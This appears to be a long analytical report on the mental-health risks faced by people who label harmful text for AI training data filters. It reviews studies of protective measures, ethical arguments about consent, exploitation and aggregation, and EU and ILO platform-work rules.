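*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) studied Google moderators who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then altered ones for two more. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026), the 76 moderators who switched to greyscale reported more positive emotion, while the 37 who switched to blurred images reported less and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative emotion. The moderators knew their images had changed, so the greyscale group may have felt better because they expected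 to.

Reviewers' accuracy seems to depend on whether they can control the blur. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked online workers to classify nine images each, six of them sexual or violent. With a strong blur that workers couldn't remove, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than with unblurred images. When workers could uncover a small area by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as with unblurred images and took about as long. Workers who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive emotion than those who saw unblurred images.

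Lewitzka and Takarangi's team then ran two larger experiments. In the first, 309 people judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in ordinary, blurred or greyscale form. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily. Anxiety, mood and the number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may explain why the blur didn't help.

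In the second experiment, 365 people chose their format, and 70 percent chose ordinary images, mostly for accuracy. Those who chose blur or greyscale thought it had softened the impact, but their anxiety and mood worsened as much as everyone else's. They also rated their intrusive memories as more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people are more likely to choose blur.

Accuracy was about 13.5 out of 14 in every group. But the researchers had adjusted the blur so that people could still recognize the images, and they scored only images that nearly everyone agreed broke the rules. Accuracy might fall more on harder cases. The sessions were also short, and few participants had worked as moderators, so the experiments can't rule out a benefit over months. Participants in the second experiment chose one format for the whole set, which gave them less control than the slider did.

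Changing how reviewers think about the images hasn't worked either. Guides for journalists suggest imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction, with reminders, on 100 people and compared them with 102 who didn't receive it. The two groups had similar anxiety, mood and intrusive memories.

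### Changing how text appears

Software can highlight the important passages in a text, show a summary first, or hide and soften details. Park and colleagues cite research showing that highlighting speeds up moderation. In their own experiment with hateful comments, the comparison group also saw the offensive phrases underlined, so the results don't show whether highlighting protects reviewers.

The three groups that judged altered comments felt as bad afterward as the comparison group. The table also shows the effects on speed and accuracy. Each group had 20 people, who judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. Mood scores ranged from −24 to 24.

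| Version of the comments | Average time | Accuracy | Hateful comments found | Fall in mood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.1 minutes | 79% | 62% | 10.1 |
| Target hidden | 18.1 minutes | 75% | 54% | 8.0 |
| Offensive wording softened | 26.1 minutes | 80% | 67% | 10.2 |
| Both, with the original a click away | 25.2 minutes | 79% | 71% | 10.7 |

Only the differences in time were statistically significant. Softening the wording made the task 44 percent longer, so the 1,500-hour labeling job would take about 2,170 hours. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have canceled out the benefit of milder language, since people had to work out what the original said. Even so, 75 percent of the people who saw only softened wording said it had protected them. Replacing the target of the hate with a fictional character may be more promising, since it reduced distress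 in a separate experiment.

Hiding details can also cause labeling errors. Some participants who saw a version with a slur concealed later wanted to delete comments they had kept. On a platform, a mistake like that would leave up one bad post, but in filter labeling, the classifier would learn from it.

Summaries have a similar problem. People who received online harassment felt better prepared for it if they read a summary first, according to research that Park and colleagues cite. But an annotator who labels a document from a model's summary may get the label wrong because the model left something out. A summary is safer as a warning that helps annotators decide whether to open the document.

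### Exposure limits, rotation and breaks

Capping exposure is the most direct protection, but nobody knows where to set the cap. Steiger and colleagues quote a clinical psychologist at Facebook who said that science had not established how much exposure is too much, and later surveys have produced conflicting results on whether extra hours do extra harm. Detectives who investigate online child abuse told researchers that it helped to start slowly, limit the amount they viewed each day and alternate it with other tasks. Casey Newton, a journalist who has interviewed more than 100 moderators, proposed a lifetime cap. No experiment appears to have compared different limits.

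Rotation works only if the employer knows what is in each queue. At TaskUs, teams assigned to milder content still periodically saw severe material, and teams assigned to the worst content also saw harmless posts.

Park and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes of review, or about an hour in an eight-hour shift. Moderators at the contractor Accenture gave a reporter documents limiting wellness time to nine minutes a day, although the company said wellness time was unlimited. What people do during breaks may matter too. Positive videos reduced negative emotions among people annotating footage of car accidents, but in another experiment, cute or awe-inspiring images left experienced moderators more stressed.

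Text annotators may need breaks even when the material is fairly mild. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, found that some people who spent long periods labeling ordinary news articles had nightmares. Its managers set aside about an hour every other week for activities such as painting or walking. Steiger and colleagues describe this practice but give no measurements of whether it helped.

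### Screening applicants

TaskUs gives applicants for moderation jobs a questionnaire on how they concentrate and handle stress. Torralba, Savio and colleagues developed it with samples from the Philippines and described its 67 questions in *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* (2023). In a later study, *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, scores predicted moderators' burnout, secondary traumatic stress and resilience.

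Screening applicants to predict who might become ill is useful, but it doesn't make the material less harmful. Applicants who need the job also have a reason to give the answers they think the employer wants. An employer that relies on screening may blame workers who become ill for being unsuitable, or stop looking for ways to reduce exposure.

Screening can also conflict with a company's usual hiring. Das and colleagues warn that moderators under 25 may be more vulnerable to stress-related disorders, yet 32 percent of the moderators in the TaskUs study of its resilience program were 18 to 24. Steiger and colleagues also recommend telling applicants plainly what they will see, which lets people withdraw if their own history makes the work risky for them.

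### The TaskUs resilience program

During shifts, TaskUs offers moderators paid sessions that use games, role play and discussion to teach ways of coping with stress, such as calming the nervous system. Savio and colleagues, all TaskUs employees, surveyed moderators every six months from May 2022 to November 2023 and published the results in *Frontiers in Psychiatry* in December 2025.

The researchers grouped the answers by time in the job. All 311 participants had a measurement in their first three months and another after 5 to 10 months, but only 131 had a third, after 11 to 16 months. The other 180, or 58 percent, may have left the company, ignored the survey or joined too late for a third measurement. Although data collection lasted 18 months, the 131 participants' first and third measurements were on average only about 11 months apart. The table gives their average scores.

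| Measure | First | Second | Third | Change from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 | Not significant |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 | Significantly worse |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 | Significantly worse |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 | Significantly worse |

The changes were small, and average burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed in the low range. Perceived stress did not change significantly between consecutive measurements, but the researchers added that questionnaire later, so nobody completed it all three times.

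TaskUs announced that the stable scores proved that such programs protect moderators, but the paper states that the lack of a control group rules out definite conclusions about cause. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from people at risk to create a control group would be unethical. They suggest comparing different programs instead, which would avoid that problem but couldn't show that any of them was better than none.

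The study had no control group, so the workers' scores might have stayed level without the program, especially since TaskUs had screened them before hiring. The first measurement came about two months into the job on average, so the baseline would already have included any harm as rapid as the Kenyan text labelers reported. An earlier study of the program's first version started two weeks into the job and found no worsening by three months, which makes large early harm less likely.

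Moderators who were struggling may also have dropped out. The published averages imply that the 180 who had no third measurement averaged 19.4 on burnout at the second, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who remained. The gap is modest, and some of the 180 had joined late, but it fits the concern that the final figures describe the healthier moderators. Averages can also hide a few people who became seriously ill.

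Among those who remained, the change in secondary traumatic stress was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 2.6 points. The program may still have helped, since burnout could have risen faster without it.

### Counseling, team support and care after the job

Counseling has a better record in other occupations. Steiger and colleagues cite a review of workplace counseling in which 80 percent of employees were satisfied and psychological symptoms generally improved. These results don't show how well counseling works for people who return to the same material the next day. Moderators also need to trust the counselor, and reporters have described allegations that counselors were pressured to reveal what Facebook moderators told them. Some moderators worry that describing what they have seen will traumatize a therapist.

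Employers can reduce strain by giving people more say over their work. The usual explanation is that high demands do the most damage when workers have little control, as when a quota sets how quickly someone must move from one video to the next. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 people who work on user safety for technology companies, most of them current or former managers or directors. Even these relatively senior staff described having heavy responsibility but limited autonomy. The researchers want companies to provide organizational support instead of leaving individuals to cope.

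Surveys of moderators link supportive colleagues with lower distress, but distressed people may also see their colleagues as less supportive. A company could test this by removing quotas for randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest, but no published study appears to have done so.

Care after the job ends is the least studied measure. Symptoms can persist or first appear after someone leaves. Steiger and colleagues cite Newton's recommendation that companies keep providing health care and counseling to former moderators. Care tied to a developer's contract stops when the developer leaves, so the developer would have to set aside money for it in advance.

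### Labeling without a live deadline

Platforms have to check posts in real time because content spreads worldwide within seconds, according to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research. Spence and DeMarco note that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and may make thousands of decisions in a shift. Delays in labeling web pages for pretraining harm nobody. Developers still have launch dates, but a developer that starts labeling early can remove most of the time pressure.

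The extra time allows much lower weekly exposure. Ten people could finish the 1,500 hours of labeling in 30 weeks if each read for five hours a week. They could read for one hour every weekday or five hours on a single day. If the risk jumps when exposure becomes daily, the single-day schedule should be safer, though five hours in a row may be hard to bear. The developer would also have to offer other work for the rest of the week, or annotators may take second jobs with material just as bad.

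Because the documents have already been collected, a classifier can sort them by topic and severity before anyone reads them. Annotators could then refuse a whole category, such as child abuse, without giving a reason. They could also skip individual documents, but these would probably include the worst ones, and the classifier would learn little about them. Labeling every skipped document "harmful" would teach the classifier to remove survivors' testimony too. It is better to offer skipped documents to someone who has agreed to read that category.

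Some reading is unnecessary. If three people give each document a yes-or-no label and the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. If the first two agree 85 percent of the time, as the two students who judged web sentences did, the 10,000 documents would need 21,500 readings instead of 30,000. That saves 425 hours without hiding any content from annotators. Annotators can also stop reading a page once its label is clear, for example when the first paragraph celebrates a massacre.

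These measures suit pretraining better than softened wording, which slows people down and can distort their labels. However, no study appears to have tested them on people who label text for a filter, so the case for them rests on reasoning about exposure.

A useful trial would randomly assign annotators to different schedules, assess them before they start, and follow everyone, including those who quit, for at least six months after the work ends. Independent researchers should run it, use clinical interviews as well as questionnaires, and check the quality of the labels. If a quarter of annotators on the usual schedule developed probable PTSD and a lighter schedule halved that rate, the trial would need about 150 people on each schedule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sama had at most 51 people labeling text for OpenAI, so several developers would probably have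 to take part.

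## Consent, exploitation and harm done for others' safety

Some annotators may become ill even if their employer is careful. A developer could answer that the annotators chose the job, that it paid better than their other options, or that a safer model helps far more people than the labeling hurts.

### What consent covers

The argument from consent has four steps.

1. Annotators choose the work over the other jobs open to them.
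2. They know enough about it for their choice to count.
3. People who knowingly accept a risk give up their complaint against whoever exposes them to it.
4. The developer therefore doesn't wrong the annotators who become ill.

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, defends a similar argument about factory workers, but his conclusion is weaker than step 4. A worker who picks a sweatshop job from a few bad options probably prefers it to the others. Anyone who removes the job harms her and overrides a decision about something central to her life, such as feeding her family. Other things being equal, then, governments and boycott organizers shouldn't take such jobs away. But Zwolinski says this doesn't make the employer's conduct permissible. He imagines a kidnapper who asks his prisoner which of two meals she wants. The kidnapper ought to serve the one she picks, but her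 choice doesn't excuse the kidnapping.

This is an argument against banning the labeling of abusive text. Whether Sama and OpenAI treated their labelers properly is a separate matter.

A common objection to step 1 is that people who must choose between a bad job and hunger aren't choosing freely. Zwolinski replies that poverty is bad because it leaves people with few options, and that taking away the best one makes things worse. This reply is a stronger argument against a ban than a defense of the employer. Landstrom argues that potential sweatshop workers face "oppressive double binds", choices that constrain them and help keep an unjust system going. On this view, people who benefit from the injustice have a duty not to put its victims in that position.

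Zwolinski also accepts that his argument weakens if the employer has closed off workers' other options. He cites a government report from 2000 on 229 export factories in El Salvador, none of which had a union with a collective contract, because employers fired and blacklisted organizers. The Kenyan moderators similarly allege that Meta told the contractor that replaced Sama not to hire them. If that is true, their willingness to work for that contractor on poor terms would show little about what they would have accepted otherwise.

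For Step 2, annotators need to know what kind of text they will read, how much of it each day and for how long, that other people have become ill doing it, who pays for treatment, and whether they can refuse a category or leave without losing pay they have earned. A general warning about "sensitive content" is not enough. The passages OpenAI sent to Nairobi grew much longer over time, so agreeing to the job at the start did not amount to consent to the later work.

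Zwolinski concedes that some harms are hard to imagine in advance. A sweatshop worker, for example, may not foresee that she could miscarry for lack of medical care. He replies that some workers do understand the risks, and a ban would override their choices too. He adds that employers and governments can inform the others, since, as the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards put it, "ignorance as such is not an irremediable state".

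Information helps less with trauma. Nobody knows what share of text annotators become ill, so no employer can tell applicants the odds. A written warning about intrusive images also gives little idea of what it is like to have them for months. But people can agree to an unmeasured risk, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug. Researchers tell them what is unknown, watch them for symptoms and let them leave at any time. An employer could offer annotators the same terms.

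Consent also has to continue after the first day. Annotators who have learned to shut down emotionally may misjudge how well they are coping, and those who fear losing their contracts may hide symptoms. They would answer more honestly in a private check with someone who has no say over renewals.

Step 3 is the weakest. Workers who agree to read disturbing text accept some risk of illness, but they don't thereby agree to go without treatment. They also can't consent for their families, and Okinyi's wife and stepdaughter never agreed to any risk.

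### Extra pay for dangerous work

Economists have a related defense. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that wages vary with how hard, dirty or disagreeable a job is. If two jobs are otherwise alike, the employer with the dangerous one has to pay more to attract workers. On this theory, an annotator who becomes ill has already been paid for the risk.

Sama's $70 monthly bonus for explicit content came to $350 over five months. If the work carried a 5 percent risk of lasting illness, the bonus amounted to $7,000 for each expected illness ($350 ÷ 0.05). US government agencies use the same kind of division to evaluate safety rules, and they value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

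The theory works only if workers know the risk, can find a similar job without that risk, and have employers competing for them. None of these conditions clearly held in Nairobi. Secrecy agreements make it harder for workers to know the risk, because former workers can't warn applicants, who then don't know to ask for more.

If an illness kept a worker on Sama's minimum salary out of work for ten years, the lost wages would come to $28,560. A 5 percent chance of that illness would mean an expected loss of $1,428. Covering it over 330 hours of labeling would take a bonus of $4.33 an hour, but the actual bonus was about 36 cents. An American on the median pay for data work would lose $226,200 and need a bonus of about $34 an hour. So even if everyone knew the risk, a market would send the worst text to the poorest workers, because they have the least pay to lose. A 1991 World Bank memo signed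 by the economist Lawrence Summers applied this reasoning to toxic waste.

A premium is also poorly targeted, because most of it goes to annotators who stay healthy. Paying 50 annotators $1,428 each would cost the employer $71,400, enough to replace ten years of wages for the two or three who become ill.

### Deals that benefit both sides and are still unfair

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen in a deal that both sides are glad to make. The argument that labeling exploits workers has four steps.

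1. A deal can leave both sides better off and still take unfair advantage of one of them.
2. Developers and outsourcing firms get cheap labeling on poor terms because annotators lack money, information and other work.
3. They could afford better terms.
4. They therefore wrong annotators, even those whom the job leaves better off.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped the modern debate, illustrated step 1 with a shipping case. A tugboat captain offered a rope to a ship in distress for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, later sued, and got £800 back. The master was better off paying £1,000 than losing his ship, but the captain had used the emergency to charge far too much.

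By Wertheimer's test, a fair price is one that an informed and unpressured buyer and seller would agree on in a competitive market. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, objects that when many people need work, a competitive market can still produce wages that nobody can live on. Past injustices, such as colonial rule and unequal trade laws, push those wages down further. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample also finds the test too conservative. Labeling may fail the test more clearly than sewing, however, because a seller who is informed about the risk of trauma would ask for much more than 36 cents an hour.

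The main objection to the whole argument is the nonworseness claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes it as the claim that dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with them if you have a right to stay away and the deal is consensual, benefits both sides and harms nobody else. Zwolinski uses it to defend sweatshop wages. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while typical farm workers earned 2,000. People criticized Nike for paying its workers too little, but hardly anyone blamed it for doing nothing for the farm workers, or blamed companies that stayed out of Indonesia. A developer that hires no Kenyan workers likewise avoids the criticism that OpenAI received for hiring dozens through Sama.

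According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim that exploiting poor people is no worse than ignoring them. Its entry adds that if the claim is true, ignoring them may be worse than we thought.

In labeling, the conditions often don't hold. A labeler who develops lasting PTSD may be worse off than if she had never taken the job, and her family may be too. Zwolinski defends only low wages. He accepts that employers can exploit workers through physical or psychological abuse, because abuse violates their rights. He gives the example of a pregnant worker who kept quiet after her employer threatened to fire her if she sought medical help, and who then miscarried. Denying care to a labeler made ill by the work is closer to that case than to paying a low wage.

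*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* takes a harder line, arguing that consent is valid in many standard cases of exploitation, so many of them aren't wrong. The magazine Noema lists features that make a charge of exploitation hard to sustain: the job beats every alternative, workers accept it with adequate knowledge, and the company keeps its legal and contractual promises. The labelers dispute that they had adequate knowledge.

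### Needs, vulnerability and weak agency

Snyder explains why an employer could owe its workers more than it owes strangers. Everyone has a general duty to help people whose basic needs are unmet, but can choose whom to help and when. Hiring someone full time turns this into a duty to that person. The employer must pass on as much of the gain from the work as it reasonably can, until the worker has enough for a decent life.

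Snyder limits this duty. An employer owes less to someone who depends on it less, so a person who pays a neighbor's child to wash a car doesn't owe the child a pension. Owners may keep enough to live well, though not in luxury. A business may pay less than a living wage if paying more would make it uncompetitive, as with Debbie, an imaginary manufacturer who sells cheap widgets at thin profit margins. Debbie must still look for inexpensive ways to help her workers, such as better safety measures or subsidized food.

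An outsourcing firm that competes for contracts on price might claim to be in Debbie's position, but a large AI developer can't, since paying a living wage would add very little to its costs. If the developer sets the price, picks the documents and decides when the work ends, it controls most of what the duty covers, even if it isn't the employer.

In reply to the nonworseness claim, Snyder says that a relationship can create new duties. It can be better to sit on the couch than to manipulate a friend into something that happens to benefit him. Snyder also compares three employers who could all afford to pay a living wage in a poor country. Quinton invests at home because he wants more profit and dislikes people of other races, Ricardo hires workers at just above subsistence pay, and Samir pays a living wage. Only Ricardo exploits anyone, but Quinton may well have the worst attitude toward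 others.

*Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, objects to Snyder's account of exploitation with a case called Clean Hands. A company would gladly hire workers abroad at one wage but knows it would then owe them a higher one, so it hires nobody. The workers lose jobs they would have welcomed, and by Snyder's account the company has done nothing wrong.

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that factory owners must pay a nonexploitative wage even though they are free not to hire. Such duties are common. Boat owners don't have to take passengers, but those who do must carry life jackets, even if the cost leads some to stay in port. The Clean Hands worry is serious where the duty is expensive, but a living wage for annotators costs too little to determine whether a developer hires anyone.

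But need can't be the whole explanation. According to the encyclopedia, two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and one rich person can buy another's yacht for an unfairly low price. A decently paid moderator in Seattle could also get an unfair deal if her employer hid what it knew about the risks.

Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, avoids having to define a fair price. She calls a market noxious if people trade without enough knowledge or control (weak agency), if some are extremely vulnerable, or if the trade leads to extreme harm for individuals or society. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013), a blog post, criticizes her for explaining weak agency through examples instead of defining it. In a later essay, Satz (2023) gives a lack of relevant information about the trade as one form of weak agency.

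Satz's discussion of the Summers memo applies closely to data labeling. Trade in toxic waste could make both rich and poor countries better off on average. But poor countries bargain from a weak position, their governments may not represent the people who would live beside the dump, and some of those people could become very ill. She cites Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who call it a "cheat" to count gains for whole countries when individuals bear the losses. Data work may likewise be good for Kenya as a whole even if it was a disaster for Okinyi.

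Satz wants the remedy to match the market's defect, such as better information for weak agency, and income support or other jobs for vulnerability. She warns that banning a noxious market can make things worse by the same standards that condemn it. To illustrate the risk of extreme harm, she discusses a *Titanic* on which passengers could buy cheaper tickets without a place in a lifeboat. She would guarantee everyone a basic level of safety, since employers could otherwise make their staff travel without lifeboats.

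The equivalent for annotators is a right to treatment that they can't sign away. Some would rather have the money, and overriding that preference looks paternalistic. But if the right were optional, an outsourcing firm could hire only applicants who gave it up.

### Jones in the transmitter room

The third defense adds up benefits across everyone who uses the model.

1. Curating the data makes the model slightly safer for each of millions of users.
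2. Added together, these gains are larger than the harm to a few annotators who become ill.
3. A harm to a few people is justified if it brings a larger total benefit.
4. The harm to the annotators is therefore justified.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects step 3 in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but nobody can free him without shutting down the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

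Scanlon's reason comes from his theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. The theory compares objections one person at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and each viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of soccer. Another million viewers would add a million weak objections, but none as strong as Jones's. In the same way, sparing a million users one rude reply each doesn't justify giving an annotator years of nightmares.

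The best objection is that we accept such trades all the time. Scanlon discusses a plan to build new transmitting towers to improve reception for many people. Some construction workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, yet most people would approve the project if the builders took reasonable precautions. Scanlon answers that banning everything that carries a risk of serious injury would be too restrictive for everyone.

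Hiring annotators resembles building the towers, because nobody knows in advance who will be hurt and the employer can take precautions. Once an annotator is ill, her situation is more like Jones's. A developer that won't pay for her treatment because the money would do more good spread across its users is acting like a broadcaster that leaves Jones where he is until the match ends.

Some benefits to users are also far more important than watching soccer. If a filter stops a chatbot from encouraging someone to commit suicide, that person's claim is at least as strong as the annotator's. When claims are about equally serious, Scanlon allows the choice to depend on how many people are on each side.

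Curation might matter even more if it helped prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a filter lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. Among 8 billion people, that saves eight lives in expectation, which outweighs two or three annotators' illnesses if we simply add up the harms. But if we compare individuals, each person's risk of death falls by one in a billion, roughly the risk of driving 400 feet in the United States, while each annotator faces a 5 percent risk of lasting illness.

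There is also no evidence for one in a billion, or for any other figure. The studies of curation measure how small models answer test questions. Multiplying an invented probability by 8 billion people could justify almost any treatment of annotators, and it also supports every other method that might reduce the risk, including those that hurt nobody.

### Judging a risk beforehand or afterward

How individual claims compare depends on when we compare them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance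 of death.

Beforehand, the riskier vaccine looks better for every child. Afterward (*ex post*), about 1,000 children will be dead, and their objection to it is far stronger than an objection to a limp. Frick still favors the riskier vaccine.

If Frick is right, a developer can justify hiring annotators as long as the job is worth the risk for each of them. But in his example the children who run the risk also get the benefit, while most of the benefit of annotation goes to users. Pay and care therefore have to make the risk worthwhile for annotators.

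The risk may also be very uneven. An average of 5 percent across 50 people could mean 45 people with a 1 percent risk and five with a 41 percent risk, perhaps because they suffered abuse as children. The job might be worth the risk for the 45 but a terrible choice for the other five. If screening could identify the five, the developer could no longer justify hiring them by pointing to the average.

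In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger argues that Frick's approach has implications most contractualists couldn't accept, and that contractualists should judge outcomes instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that if a risk was fair to everyone beforehand, it is hard to explain why the person it injures is owed anything afterward. The paper deals with risks that societies run routinely, whereas Frick's cases are one-off decisions. Labeling is closer to the routine kind, since each new category or language can require another team.

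Developers can consider both annotators' prospects and what actually happens to them. Prospects are a sensible basis for deciding whether to start a project, because nobody can know the outcomes yet. Once an annotator is ill, the help she gets should depend on what has happened to her. A promise of treatment also improves annotators' prospects, so they would have reason to demand one before they started.

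### Whether the harm is necessary

Serious harm is harder to justify when a less harmful method gives the same result. Medical research has long applied this principle. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, permits experiments on people only if researchers can't get the results in another way, and requires them to avoid unnecessary suffering.

For curation, this means comparing the planned method with the next best one rather than with doing nothing. The next best method might be to add good examples, or to build the filter from a model's labels or existing human labels. The developer could also delay the release or keep the model away from the users most at risk.

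Developers who object that human labels may always be slightly better than machine labels can test this. At what Tice and colleagues paid per model, a developer could train one small model on data filtered with human labels and another on data filtered with machine labels for about $70,000 together. It would need several runs of each to rule out chance. If those runs show no detectable difference, any remaining advantage of human labels is too small to justify making anyone ill.

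### Who should do the reading

People will probably still have to do some unpleasant reading, if only to check what a filter missed. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks how a society should distribute hard work, meaning dangerous, grueling or dirty work that nobody wants. Societies usually give it to people with the least power. Walzer thinks that citizens should share some of it, as they share military service in wartime, and that everyone should do at least a symbolic amount of the dirty work. Few people could mine safely without training, so for mining he would have society pay for safety research, health care and early retirement.

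An AI company could ask its own engineers and managers to read some of the text. Researchers already do this on a small scale. Tice and colleagues, for example, labeled the documents used to check their blocklist. A point about the *Titanic* by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, which Satz cites, supports the idea. A captain sure of a place in the lifeboat may steer a riskier course. Similarly, managers who had read 250 accounts of abuse in a shift might set a lower quota.

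If a single week of reading carries most of the risk, though, spreading the work across the company could make more people ill. Walzer's approach to mining would then be the better model. A few well-paid volunteers would do the reading, and the company would cover their care for as long as they needed it. Engineers with savings and other job offers can also leave more easily than people on short contracts in Nairobi, which makes their consent more reliable.

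### A case with 50 annotators

Suppose a developer plans to hire 50 annotators for 330 hours each to build a filter that makes its model less cruel, and each annotator has a 5 percent risk of lasting illness. Interviews with Seattle moderators found a PTSD rate close to that, though the job may not have caused it. On average, 2.5 of the 50 annotators would become ill. The chance that none would is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and there is a one in ten chance that five or more would.

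The benefits in the table are based on invented numbers. In this example, the model gives 10 cruel replies per million conversations without curation. It has a billion conversations a year and stays in use for two years, and one cruel reply in 1,000 leads to serious harm, such as a suicide attempt.

| Method | Cruel replies per million | Serious harms to users prevented | Expected illnesses among readers |
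|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good examples added, no filter | 8.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter with model labels, five human checkers | 8.1 | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| Filter with labels from 50 annotators | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |

Compared with doing nothing, hiring the 50 annotators prevents four serious harms and causes 2.5 illnesses, which might be defensible. But compared with using five checkers, it prevents only 0.2 more serious harms and causes 2.25 more illnesses, so it fails the necessity test. Using the five checkers is easier to defend, since it prevents 0.8 more serious harms than good examples alone and causes 0.25 illnesses.

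Other assumptions would change the answer. If adding good examples did nothing about cruelty and the model-labeled filter only reduced cruel replies to 9 per million, the 50 annotators would prevent two more serious harms and cause 2.25 more illnesses, which is roughly even. If one cruel reply in 100 led to serious harm, they would prevent 20 more serious harms, and the case for hiring them would be strong.

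The developer would still owe the annotators fair terms. At $2 an hour, each would earn $660, but a 5 percent risk of losing ten years' wages is an expected loss of $1,428 for someone on Sama's minimum salary. The job would therefore leave annotators worse off on average, and the nonworseness claim wouldn't apply. Without cover for lost wages, they would be worse off on average if the illness lasted more than about four and a half years, even before counting treatment, suffering or what they could have earned elsewhere.

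## What governance requires now and what it should require

No country appears to have a law written for people who label harmful text for AI developers. General labor laws may cover them, depending on where they work, who employs them and how large the developer is. The newest come from the European Union and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards.

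### Platform work in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is best known for protecting delivery riders and taxi drivers. It applies to companies that organize paid work by individuals at a customer's request, provide the service at least partly online, and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A website that hands out labeling tasks fits that definition. An outsourcing firm that employs annotators in its own offices might also fit if it tracks them with software, but a court would have to decide.

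If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees get the minimum wage and sick pay, which many freelancers do not. Platforms must also explain how their automated systems judge workers, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker.

Member states had to pass national laws implementing the directive by December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's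 Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in passing rules on whistleblowers.

The directive covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so an annotator in Nairobi who works for a German platform has no rights under it.

It also places no duties on the customer. When a platform gets workers through an intermediary, such as a subcontractor, those workers must get the same protection as the platform's own, and governments must make the two companies jointly liable "where appropriate". An AI developer that buys labels from the platform is only the recipient of the service, so this liability does not extend to it.

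The directive's health rules cover platforms' software, not the content workers read. Platforms must assess the psychological risks of their monitoring and decision-making systems and may not use them to put undue pressure on workers. A timer that enforces a harsh quota would break this rule, but six hours a day of reading about torture at a comfortable pace would not. An older EU directive on workplace safety covers the risk from such content because it requires employers to assess risks of every kind, but it does not protect genuine freelancers.

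One provision could make it harder to protect annotators. From recruitment onward, platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This would rule out software that watches annotators for signs of distress, and probably also a resilience questionnaire like the one TaskUs uses, if a program scored it. The ban is sensible, since a platform could use the same data to dismiss workers who seemed fragile. But it means a person has to check how annotators are coping, preferably a clinician who doesn't report to the platform.

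### The ILO's platform convention

The ILO adopted its first convention on platform work, Convention 193, on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labeling and content moderation among the jobs the convention covers. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) doesn't name either job, but it covers online work that a platform organizes using automated decision-making.

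Countries that ratify the convention must take measures to prevent occupational diseases and other injuries to platform workers' health that arise from their work. This duty covers freelancers as well as employees, and the wording is broad enough to include PTSD from reading. On this point the convention goes further than the EU directive.

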